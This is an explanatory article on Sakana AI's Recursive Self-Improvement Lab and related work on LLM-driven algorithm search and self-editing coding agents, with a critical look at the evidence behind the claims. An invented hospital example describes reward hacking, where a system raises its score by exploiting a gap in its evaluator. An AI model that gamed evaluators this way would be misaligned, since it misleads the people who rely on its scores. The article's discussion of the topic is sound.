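# Sakana AI's Recursive Self-Improvement Lab

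## What did Sakana AI launch in June 2026, and what is recursive self-improvement?

The Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, or RSI Lab, is a research group inside Sakana AI, an artificial intelligence company in Tokyo. The company announced the group on 5 June 2026. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes the group's task as "redesigning the AI development process itself with AI". That process includes designing the network, preparing data, writing the training code and testing the result. Sakana AI wants AI systems, which have so far served as tools, to do this work as autonomous researchers. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system improves the means of improving AI, so that each round of work helps the next.

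The lab works directly with David Ha, the company's co-founder and chief executive, and researches language models, world models and the self-improvement loop meant to connect them, according to Sakana AI's recruiting page for the lab. (A world model predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that an agent can plan or train inside it.) The lab's program manager will manage its budget and report regularly on its projects to Ha and the leadership team, according to the job listing *プログラムマネージャー、RSI Lab*. Another listing under the lab's name, *パブリックセクタースペシャリスト(RSI Lab)*, is for a specialist who will write documents connecting the company's technology to ministries' budget requests and policy-making. The lab therefore seems to be seeking public money as well as money from investors.

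Sakana AI also pursues better AI by means other than self-improvement. In September 2026 it introduced a separate Frontier Intelligence Group, which looks for advances beyond the current practice of scaling up one network design. *Introducing Sakana AI's Frontier Intelligence Group* (Sakana AI, 2026) describes RSI as a natural way to search for the next breakthrough but adds that the breakthrough may come from somewhere else.

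Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in July 2023. Ha had led the Tokyo research team of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and before that had run interest-rate trading at Goldman Sachs in Japan. Jones co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Ito began his career at Japan's foreign ministry and later held executive posts at the online marketplace Mercari and at Stability AI, according to Sakana AI's company page. The company's name is Japanese for fish, which Ha says reflects the idea that intelligence lies in the school rather than the single fish. Much of its early research applied this idea by combining existing models instead of training large new ones.

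Sakana AI has raised a lot of money for a Japanese startup, but little compared with the largest American laboratories. SiliconANGLE's *Sakana AI lands $135M on $2.635B valuation to accelerate frontier research* (2025) reported that its latest funding round, the Series B, raised 20 billion yen. According to figures that Sakana AI updated on 9 April 2026, the round grew to about 32 billion yen ($200 million), which brought the total raised since the company's founding to about 66 billion yen ($412 million) and its value after the round to about 432 billion yen ($2.7 billion). Its customers include the bank MUFG and Daiwa Securities, and it is expanding into defence and manufacturing. On 10 November 2026, Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027*, citing unnamed sources, that the company had begun preparing to list its shares. The company replied on X that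 it had no near-term plans to do so, according to Wang Yi (王一, 2026) in *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？*, an article from the Chinese outlet Guancha. Both statements could be true if the company doesn't consider autumn 2027 near-term.

### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic description of recursive self-improvement in his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

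Good's argument gives a reason to expect a next step, but it does not establish how large that step will be. If the first round of improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before (5, then 2.5, then 1.25), the total gain never exceeds 20 points, even though every machine produces a better successor. If each round instead adds a tenth more than the last, the total grows without limit. Both series are recursive, and engineers can find out which one a real system is following only by measuring it. Good also did not specify which part of the machine changes or how the machine tells a better design from a worse one.

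Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who took up those problems in the 1980s, recently began working with the lab. Sakana AI announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) that he would be its chief scientific advisor. His 1987 diploma thesis applied evolutionary search to itself. Programs competed to solve a task at the lowest level, and the level above evolved better methods for breeding those programs. Further levels could in principle improve the methods used by the level below. In 1993 he described a neural network that could read and rewrite its own weights, the numbers set during training, including the weights that control the rewriting. Researchers call such designs self-referential because the system can learn to change its own learning procedure. He later continued this line of work with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite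 will help.

Schmidhuber's own definition of RSI is correspondingly strict. At a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October 2026, he described a system that learns a skill, improves how it learns, then improves how it makes that improvement, and so on (edited proceedings in Sakana AI, 2026). He added that, in practice, the system must receive an evaluation of its own behaviour from the environment as an input. A drawing he made in 1990 already shows a small robot whose control network receives a reward signal and readings from pain sensors.

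The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* describes RSI more loosely, as AI systems that repeatedly redesign and improve themselves in a compounding cycle. Sakana AI gave its lab a still looser task, to redesign AI development with AI, which a company could do while stopping well short of recursion. For example, if a model discovers a better training method, and human engineers adopt it and then carry on as before, AI has improved AI once. The process becomes recursive when the improved system makes the next improvement, forming a closed loop.

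### The parts of a self-improving system

Sakana AI's work in this field mostly starts from a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and can then write prose and code. The network's weights store what it has learned, and changing them takes more training. The first stage of training, called pre-training, uses very large amounts of text and usually costs the most.

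An LLM alone only returns text. To make it act, programmers surround it with a scaffold, which is ordinary code that supplies prompts, offers tools such as a code editor or a terminal, stores notes, and determines when to call the model again. The LLM and its scaffold together make an agent, which works through a task in steps. Since the scaffold is code and LLMs can write code, an agent can edit its own scaffold with some model calls. Retraining the LLM's weights takes much more compute, so the scaffold is the easiest part of an agent to put inside a self-improvement loop.

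Any such loop also needs an evaluator, a program or test that scores candidates and so determines which ones the search keeps. In the simplest case, the evaluator runs a piece of code and measures how fast it finishes or how many answers it gets right. Harder cases, such as judging the worth of a scientific idea, have no similarly simple measure.

Program evolution combines these parts. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier programs. An LLM rewrites the parent, the evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the better or more novel versions enter the archive, where they can become parents. The cycle repeats dozens to thousands of times. Researchers call a search sample-efficient if it needs few candidates to reach a given result. Sample efficiency matters because every candidate requires at least one LLM call and one evaluator run, and if the candidate is a method for training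 models, a single run may require training a whole model.

### Four questions for any claim of self-improvement

The phrase "self-improving AI" covers systems that differ a great deal, and four questions help to separate them:

1. What does the system change: a separate program, its own scaffold, its weights, or the method of training?
2. What judges the change?
3. What stays fixed?
4. Does the changed thing carry out the next round of improving?

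An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A hospital has an agent that writes software to schedule nurses' night shifts. The evaluator tests each version on last year's staffing records and counts the broken rules, such as a night shift with no rest day after it. The original version breaks 40 rules. Overnight, the agent tries 200 rewrites and ends with a version that breaks 12.

The rota software changed, but the LLM's weights, the agent's scaffold, the staffing records and the rule counter used to evaluate the software stayed the same. The new software can't carry out another round of improvement because it only makes rotas, and the agent is no better at rewriting software on the second night than it was on the first. The hospital gets better software, but the agent does not improve itself, however many nights it runs.

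Now the hospital also lets the agent edit its own scaffold. The agent adds a step to review past failures before each rewrite. It then needs 120 attempts to bring another ward's rota software down to 12 broken rules, compared with 200 for the old agent. The hospital keeps the new agent, which makes the next edit to the scaffold. The loop is now closed, but only around a small part of the system, because people still supply the weights and the rule counter. If later versions need 110 attempts and then 107, the loop is still closed, but its gains are running out.

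In the second arrangement, the hospital counted how many attempts the agent needed, which is close to measuring its skill at improving software. If it had looked only at the final rota, it might have kept an agent that was good at rotas but poor at editing scaffolds, and the next round would have gone worse. A self-improvement loop that selects for performance on ordinary tasks assumes that agents that get better at those tasks also get better at editing scaffolds. That may well be true of a programming agent, because editing a scaffold is programming, but it is much less obvious for an agent that makes rotas.

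Evaluators also have gaps. If the hospital's rule counter never checks whether each shift has a nurse, an empty rota would break none of the rules it counts and would get a perfect score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score by exploiting a gap in the evaluator instead of doing the intended task better. A held-out test, which uses data not used in the search, would show whether a real gain carries over to a new ward, but it would miss the empty rota if the same faulty counter did the scoring.

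The fixed parts can also mislead. If the hospital switches to a stronger LLM halfway through the experiment, the results will probably improve even if none of the agent's edits to its scaffold helped. To tell whether the edits helped, the hospital would have to compare the old and new scaffolds using the new LLM.

### The plan and its starting point

The lab's plan has four phases. Sakana AI begins with agent-native models, which are language models and world simulators that it designs from the outset for open-ended work by agents rather than for chat. The next phase is named after The AI Scientist, the company's existing system for automated research, and has these models do research from start to finish. In the recursive self-improvement phase, agents write, benchmark and verify the code of the foundation models they run on, which are large general-purpose models that serve as the base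 for many applications.

The last phase, democratized AI, is more a hoped-for outcome than an engineering project. Sakana AI believes that self-improvement can work with modest computing power, which would let countries and institutions without giant data centres build the AI they need. The Decoder calls this plausible but "still a strategic bet".

The plan centers on a loop in which agent-native models power an AI Scientist, which in turn builds better agent-native models. The phases describe how these parts depend on each other more than the order of the company's work, since it published The AI Scientist in 2024, two years before it named agent-native models as the first phase. Ha gave a more concrete version at the October symposium, saying the company intends to pre-train its own language models and world models, have them work together on difficult tasks, and refine them through the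 AI Scientist's loop. According to Ha, the plan differs little from Schmidhuber's old pairing of a controller, which chooses actions, with a world model, which predicts their results.

As described, this loop meets the strict definition of RSI because the foundation model itself changes, including its architecture, and the changed model powers the agents that do the next round of work. Each round would include building and testing a new model, so it would be far slower and more expensive than one in which an agent edits its scaffold. Agents are to benchmark and verify their own code, but Sakana AI did not specify who chooses the benchmarks or which decisions people will still make, beyond a general promise of verifiable safeguards.

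Nor did the company put dates on the four phases or publish a budget or headcount for the lab. The Decoder and Riethmüller, in *AIs that program themselves*, covered the launch independently and give no such figures either. Riethmüller also points out that many AI companies already experiment with RSI. What sets Sakana AI's version apart is mainly the wager on doing it cheaply, together with the research that the company had already done. The announcement lists six projects as the lab's foundations:

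- LLM-Squared (2024) had an LLM invent new methods for training LLMs.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of its variants.
- ShinkaEvolve (2025) is an open-source program-evolution system built to need few attempts.
- ALE-Agent (2025) writes programs for optimization contests and draws lessons from its failed attempts.
- Digital Red Queen (2026) uses LLMs to write programs that fight one another in Core War, a game set inside a simulated computer.
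- The AI Scientist (2024–2026) takes a research project from the idea through the experiments to a written and reviewed paper.

Sakana AI presents all six as practical milestones on the way to self-improving AI. But going by its short descriptions, only the Darwin Gödel Machine has an agent that rewrites its own code. ALE-Agent learns from its own mistakes, which is a weaker form of self-change. The other four apply an LLM to something outside the agent: a training method, an algorithm, a fighting program or a paper.

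## How can language models discover better algorithms?

LLM-Squared and ShinkaEvolve both use an LLM to write algorithms. Most algorithms an LLM writes in such a search are no better than existing ones. The search can still succeed, because a computer runs and scores every candidate, and one good candidate in a hundred is enough.

### LLM-Squared and the search for a training method

In June 2024, a team from Sakana AI, Oxford and Cambridge used GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, to look for a better way to do preference optimization, the stage of training that moves an LLM's answers toward the ones people prefer. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes the search.

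A pre-trained language model can continue almost any text, sometimes in harmful or useless ways. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In the older method for using these choices, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer a person would choose. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

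Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. It compares the LLM in training with a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. For each pair of answers it computes one number, ρ (rho):

ρ = log( p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) )

Here p is the probability that the LLM in training gives an answer, and p_ref is the probability that the reference gives it. At the start the two models are identical, so ρ is 0. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, ρ is about 1.39. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make smaller, is

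DPO loss = log( 1 + exp(−βρ) )

where the constant β (beta) controls how closely training holds the LLM to the reference. This loss falls steadily as ρ rises, so training always pushes the LLM toward the chosen answer.

Other formulas in ρ also give working training methods. Researchers had already tried a squared loss and a hinge loss, which stops pushing once βρ reaches 1, and it was unclear which shape was best. Lu and colleagues handed the question to GPT-4 in a loop with five steps:

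1. The prompt shows GPT-4 the code of several existing losses, each with the score it earned.
2. GPT-4 returns a short piece of reasoning, a name and Python code for a new loss.
3. A program tests whether the code runs. If it fails, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again.
4. A training script uses the new loss to train a version of Google's Gemma model with 7 billion weights. Everything else about the training stays the same.
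5. The trained model answers the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. The average mark goes back into the conversation, and GPT-4 proposes the next loss.

The log of one run shows uneven progress. GPT-4 began by adding a fixed margin to the DPO loss, and the score fell from 7.89 to 7.71. A margin that varied with the model's confidence did worse, at 7.52. GPT-4 then added the DPO and hinge losses together (7.74) and, on the next attempt, gave the DPO part more weight (7.86). In its written reasoning, it wrongly ranked the fixed-margin loss above the hinge loss, which had scored 7.88, and the simple sum above DPO. Such errors could misdirect its next proposal but could not change any candidate's score. In a smaller experiment with image classifiers, GPT-4 found worse losses and no longer refined its earlier ideas when the researchers withheld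 the scores.

### The loss that GPT-4 found

The team evaluated about 100 losses, listed the seven best and tested them on other tasks. It then picked one that did consistently well and named it DiscoPOP, for Discovered Preference Optimization:

DiscoPOP loss = (1 − w) · log( 1 + exp(−βρ) ) + w · exp(−βρ)

w = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−βρ / 0.05) )

The first part is the DPO loss and the second is an exponential loss. The weight w moves from the first to the second as ρ rises. With β at 0.05, the value used throughout the search, the two losses compare as follows:

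| ρ | Weight w on the exponential part | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.00 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| −2.37 | 0.09 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

The losses behave alike at very low and very high values of ρ. In between, from about −2.37 to 1.44, the DiscoPOP loss rises with ρ. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes a pair in this range down toward −2.37, where the LLM slightly favours the rejected answer. Every pair starts at 0, inside this range. A human designer would probably have taken the rising section for a bug and removed it.

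Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip may trap pairs with unreliable labels. They checked this on a task in which a small model learned to write positive film reviews. About 1.35% of the training pairs lay in the range. The two reviews in those pairs were unusually close in quality, with a sentiment classifier scoring them 0.98 apart on average, compared with 3.86 for all pairs. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the dip improves the trained model.

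The margins over DPO are small. On MT-Bench, the test used to guide the search, DiscoPOP scored 7.916 and DPO 7.888. An official public model made with the same DPO recipe scored 7.810, so the two DPO models differed more from each other than DiscoPOP did from the better one. High MT-Bench scores were evidently a poor guide to performance elsewhere, since the loss that scored highest in the search, at 7.978, did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a held-out test in which an LLM judge compares answers to single questions.

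DiscoPOP did better than the team's DPO model on AlpacaEval. Its answers beat GPT-4's in 13.21% of comparisons, compared with 11.23% for DPO, each with a standard error of about one point. After correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the figures were 14.78% and 12.81%, but the official DPO model reached 14.73%. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO was slightly ahead on most measures. For example, its summaries beat the human-preferred ones 88.27% of the time, compared with 87.63% for DiscoPOP's. The team also used these held-out results to choose DiscoPOP from the seven finalists, so they are a less independent check than "held-out" suggests. The evidence supports calling DiscoPOP a competitive loss function but is too thin to rank it above DPO in general.

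DiscoPOP works only for a limited range of β. In the film-review task, training failed to converge when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. At 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and the model broke down. This is probably because the search tried only a β of 0.05.

In a related fault, GPT-4's code calculated w from ρ alone, so changing β would have changed the shape of the loss. The researchers fixed this by replacing ρ with βρ and dividing by 0.05, which gives the formula above. Sakana AI's launch announcement describes DiscoPOP as "discovered and written entirely by an LLM". This is true of the version that earned the MT-Bench score, but people had to correct it before it could work at other settings.

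Searching this way also means training and testing an LLM for every candidate. Researchers avoided some of that work in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) by tuning a loss on simulated robots before applying it to LLMs. They considered the two approaches complementary.

LLM-Squared changes the loss used to train Gemma, and GPT-4 judges each change by scoring the trained model on MT-Bench. GPT-4, the Gemma starting model, the data and the other training settings stay fixed. Gemma never proposes a loss, so the search does not improve the model that runs it. Lu and colleagues mention as future work that the models the search produces could write the code for later searches.

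### From one formula to whole programs

LLM-Squared searched for one kind of formula and kept its attempts in a single conversation. Later systems search for programs of almost any kind and keep their attempts in an archive. The best known is AlphaEvolve, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple starting program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The user typically also provides the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

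AlphaEvolve evolves programs with two LLMs. A fast model, Gemini Flash, supplies many ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies fewer but better ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the team applied the system to more than 50 open mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969.

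Google did not release the code. In September 2025, Sakana AI published an open-source alternative, *ShinkaEvolve*. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe it as far more sample-efficient and write that earlier systems typically need thousands of attempts to find a good program. ShinkaEvolve is designed to waste fewer attempts by choosing which program to change, which changes to discard without running them, and which LLM to use.

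**Picking a parent.** The archive holds a fixed number of programs (40 in the main experiment), divided into separate groups called islands so that the whole search does not settle on one idea too early. ShinkaEvolve picks an island at random and then draws a parent from it. A program's chance of being the parent is proportional to

1 / ( 1 + exp(−λ(F − M)) ) × 1 / ( 1 + N )

where F is the program's score, M is the median score on the island, N is the number of offspring the program already has, and λ (lambda) sets how much the score counts. Suppose that M is 2.5 and λ is 10. A program that scores 2.6 and has four offspring gets 0.73 × 0.2, or about 0.15. A program that scores 2.5 and has none gets 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. The weaker program is more than three times as likely to be the parent, because the search has not yet explored where it leads.

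The LLM receives the parent program and a few others, some high-scoring and some chosen at random. It may edit a few lines of the parent, rewrite all of it, or combine it with another program.

LLMs often return something very close to what they were shown, so ShinkaEvolve checks for near-copies before it runs a new program. It converts the code into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and compares it with the embeddings of the other programs on the island. If the similarity to any of them exceeds 0.95, a second LLM judges whether the difference is meaningful, and ShinkaEvolve rejects the program without running it if the difference is not.

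The main experiment used five LLMs of different strengths, and which one works best can change during the search. ShinkaEvolve treats the choice of LLM as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays best while still playing. Each LLM gets credit for its past results, plus a bonus if the search has rarely used it. The credit for a new program is exp(g) − 1, where g is its gain over its parent or the initial program, whichever scored higher. A program with no gain gets no credit. A gain of 1 gets about 16 times as much credit as a gain of 0.1, so the rule favours LLMs that occasionally make large improvements over those that make many small ones.

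Every few rounds another LLM also summarizes what has worked so far and adds its advice to the prompt.

Lange and colleagues tested the three choices by removing or replacing them. Their parent selection beat a search that always built on the best program so far, which improved quickly and then stalled. It also beat a search that always went back to the initial program. Rejecting near-copies by embedding brought a substantial gain, and the LLM judge added little to it. The evidence for the bandit is less clear. Lange and colleagues call its advantage over a random choice of LLM significant in the text, but write in the graph's caption that it "slightly improves" performance.

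### Packing 26 circles

The best-known test of ShinkaEvolve is a geometry problem that AlphaEvolve had also worked on. The task is to place 26 circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1 so that no circles overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best published sum before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 after 150 samples. Its winning program starts with a spiral of circles, improves their positions and sizes with a standard optimization routine, and occasionally disturbs the arrangement to avoid getting stuck on one that small changes can't improve.

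The two systems faced different checks. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, while others allow a tiny amount. The 150-sample run used a check with a tolerance of one millionth. Lange and colleagues showed that this tolerance hardly affects the answer, since shrinking every radius by a hundred-millionth made the packing exact. When they ran the search again with AlphaEvolve's exact check, it still beat AlphaEvolve's score but needed more than 150 samples.

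Other LLM-based systems have since reached almost the same sum, among them those in *The FM Agent* (2025) and *EvoDuet* (2026):

| System | Sum of radii, 26 circles |
|---|---|
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586276 |
| *The FM Agent* | 2.63597400 |
| ShinkaEvolve, exact check | 2.63597771 |
| ShinkaEvolve, 150 samples, radii shrunk afterwards | 2.63598284 |
| *EvoDuet* | 2.63598308 |

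ShinkaEvolve's score is about 0.005% better than AlphaEvolve's. Several systems now score nearly the same, so the number of samples each one uses is a better measure of its search than the score.

That number depends heavily on the information the LLM is given at the start. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) prints the prompt that ShinkaEvolve uses for this problem. The prompt includes the best known sum, advice to use circles of different sizes with some at the corners and edges, and the names of the optimization routines in SciPy, a standard Python library. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that had little expert advice.

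The hint about SciPy may be the most valuable. In experiments with another evolutionary search, *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) traced success on the 26-circle problem to when the LLM first wrote a program that called a SciPy optimizer. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best known result, every run that finished above 0.99 had built on such a program. In one run, the LLM arranged circles by hand-written rules for 437 generations, and its best score stayed at 0.82.

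Evolution may add little once a program calls a good optimizer. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote the circle problem as equations and inequalities and gave it to two general-purpose solvers, with no LLM involved. They matched the best known packings for almost every number of circles they tried. For 32 circles they got 2.93957, beating AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. Sakana AI claims in its launch announcement that ShinkaEvolve used 150 samples to solve problems "that brute-force search treats as intractable". For circle packing, ordinary optimization software is a better comparison than brute-force search because it handles the problem well.

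ShinkaEvolve has also helped with less tidy problems. For the 2025 ICFP programming contest, Sakana AI used it to speed up the team's hand-written code for translating a puzzle into logical constraints. After 320 trials, the code ran ten times as fast.

### A loss for Mixture-of-Experts models

The experiment closest to self-improvement concerned the training of LLMs. Many current LLMs are Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) models. Each MoE layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have a very large number of weights but use only a small fraction of them for each token. Routers tend to favour some experts, so the others get few tokens and learn little. Developers counter this with a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty for uneven routing.

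A common version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. It then adds up the products, multiplies the sum by the number of experts and averages over the layers. Perfectly even routing gives a value of 1. The value rises only slightly when a few experts get no tokens. For example, it is about 1.07 when 60 of 64 experts share the tokens evenly and the other 4 get none.

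ShinkaEvolve searched for a better loss formula. For each candidate, the evaluator trained a small mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 556 million weights and 64 experts on 2 billion tokens, then scored it on how well it predicted text and how evenly it used its experts. Because every candidate required its own training run, the search ran for only 30 rounds. The best loss it found keeps the standard formula and adds a penalty for any expert that receives less than 0.1% of a layer's tokens, which is about a fifteenth of an even share. The penalty grows when the router sends most tokens to a few experts and disappears once every expert is above the threshold.

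Lange and colleagues then used the new loss to train a model about five times as large on nearly 30 billion tokens. They compared it with the standard loss at three penalty strengths, and the new loss consistently did better. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* reports a 5.81% reduction in inefficient routing and an average gain of 1.73% over seven benchmarks. Lange and colleagues note that the larger model's design was quite similar to the one used in the search and that its training was short by the standards of real LLMs.

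It is also unclear how the new term has any effect. In the example with 4 neglected experts, it adds about 0.0002 to the loss, while the standard formula already adds 0.07 for the same unevenness. A small term can still matter over thousands of training steps, and the version with the new term did better at all three strengths, which makes pure luck a less likely explanation. Repeating the larger training runs with different random seeds would show more reliably whether the term helps.

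### Do simpler methods work as well?

Gideoni and colleagues tested this directly. Their work came partly from inside Sakana AI. Sebastian Risi works there, Yonatan Gideoni did some of the research as an intern there, and Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's lead author, helped with the runs. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that each fit in one Python file. Random sampling uses an LLM to generate many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, adds a random selection of the programs that ran without errors to the LLM's prompt, and generates another batch. Neither method selects programs by score, as an evolutionary method would, until the final choice.

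Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and random sampling did so on four. Each method used the same prompts and had a budget of $20 per problem. ShinkaEvolve was better at circle packing, where random sampling reached 2.632 and sequential sampling 2.63590. On a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both sampling methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the results do not show that a cheap search can replace every expensive one.

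The comparison has weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem because the experiments were expensive, and luck plays a large part in such searches. The simple methods also spent their whole budget on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve divided its budget between that model and two cheaper ones. This is a fair test of what $20 buys, but it doesn't isolate the value of the evolutionary components. Some of them may well help. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own elaborate evolutionary system outperformed ShinkaEvolve and a second open-source rival on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

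Other studies also support simple methods. A system described in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) makes one LLM call per round, keeps no archive of programs and fits in a single script. For $28, it broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings. Gideoni and colleagues cite work by George Tsoukalas and others, who found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, even with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

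In the most important result for self-improvement, Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design an agent scaffold for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The winning design has three "experts" that each solve the problem, a reviewer that criticizes each solution, and an editor that writes the final answer, for a total of seven LLM calls. The team reported that it clearly beat simpler scaffolds, including majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers from the LLM.

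Gideoni and colleagues tested such scaffolds again, using ten runs per question instead of the search's three. The scaffolds were less accurate on the problems used in the search than first reported. On problems from the following year, the scaffolds from every automated search did worse than majority voting, and ShinkaEvolve's was no better than the one from random sampling. A search that tries dozens of scaffolds on only 30 questions, with a few runs each, will tend to keep one that scored well by luck. When the researchers gave promising candidates extra runs before choosing, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. An agent that edits its own scaffold risks the same mistake, since it also has to use noisy scores to choose which version of itself to keep.

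ShinkaEvolve also lost to both simple methods on eight of ten programming-contest problems when each method could write 50 programs. Lange and colleagues had reported an average gain of 2.3% on these problems, but they started from strong programs that ALE-Agent had written. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve can spend too long on a poor approach because it makes small edits, strictly one after another.

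### Where the loop stays open

Reformulating a problem can improve results more than changing the search method. One of the nine mathematical problems is to find the smallest possible value of a certain bound. AlphaEvolve and the other methods had all lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. This new formulation, which people devised, produced a gain about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

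How much work this takes depends on the problem. Google DeepMind says it set up most of AlphaEvolve's first mathematical experiments within hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. ShinkaEvolve also needs people to define the objective and the evaluation. Lange and colleagues list this among its limitations, along with its restriction to problems with a clear numerical score.

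In terms of the four questions, ShinkaEvolve changes a program, and an evaluator written by people scores it. The LLMs' weights, the evaluator and the search rules stay fixed. Within a run, the system adjusts which LLM it uses and what advice goes into the prompt, but it cannot change the rules for those adjustments. The finished program packs circles or balances experts, but does not write the next program.

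Like DiscoPOP, the load-balancing loss could become part of a closed loop if someone trained a new LLM with it and used that LLM to run the next search. Google has come closer to this at full scale. AlphaEvolve, which is powered by Gemini models, found a faster way to carry out a matrix operation used in training Gemini. This sped up the operation by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google was also regularly using the system to design its next AI chips by May 2026. But a faster training run produces the same Gemini sooner, and the next search gets a better LLM only if engineers use the time saved to improve the model.

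## Can an agent improve itself by rewriting its own code?

In 2025, researchers from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. Each new version can make the next edit. In LLM-Squared and ShinkaEvolve, by contrast, the code that runs the search does not change during a run. The DGM is named after Darwinian evolution and the Gödel machine, a theoretical self-improving machine that Schmidhuber had designed two decades earlier.

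### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber set out his design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a program that starts with a goal, written as a number to maximize, and axioms that describe its hardware, code and goal. One part of the program, the proof searcher, searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would be useful. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can change any of its code, including the proof searcher.

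The machine must prove that switching to the new code now is worth more than keeping the old code and searching for a better rewrite. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber concludes from this that every rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

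This guarantee covers only what the machine can prove from its axioms. A programmer can sometimes prove that a new sorting routine returns the same list in fewer steps. But proving that a new search tool will help an LLM fix more bugs would require a theory that predicts how the LLM will use the tool, and nobody has one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system help. It gives the example of a testing tool designed for one setup, which may confuse the agent in another.

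The DGM therefore makes the change first, then tests the new agent on programming tasks. Testing is far easier than proving that a change will help, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. A change can raise the score by luck, or help now without leading to further improvements. The DGM keeps an archive of earlier agents so that it can return to one and try different changes.

Other LLM agents edited their own code before the DGM did. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Gödel Agent as the first LLM-based framework of this kind. It also covers SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which edits its whole codebase and always uses the best version so far to make the next edit. The DGM differs from SICA mainly in letting weaker agents produce new versions too.

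### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM starts with one deliberately simple agent. In the main experiment, this agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, and had two tools, one for running terminal commands and one for displaying or overwriting whole files.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The DGM uses the same kind of rule as ShinkaEvolve but compares each score with a fixed 50% instead of a median. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

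1 / ( 1 + exp(−10(s − 0.5)) ) × 1 / ( 1 + n )

where s is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves only 20% of the tasks and has no children has almost the same chance as one that solves half and has nine. Every agent keeps some chance of selection unless it has a perfect score.

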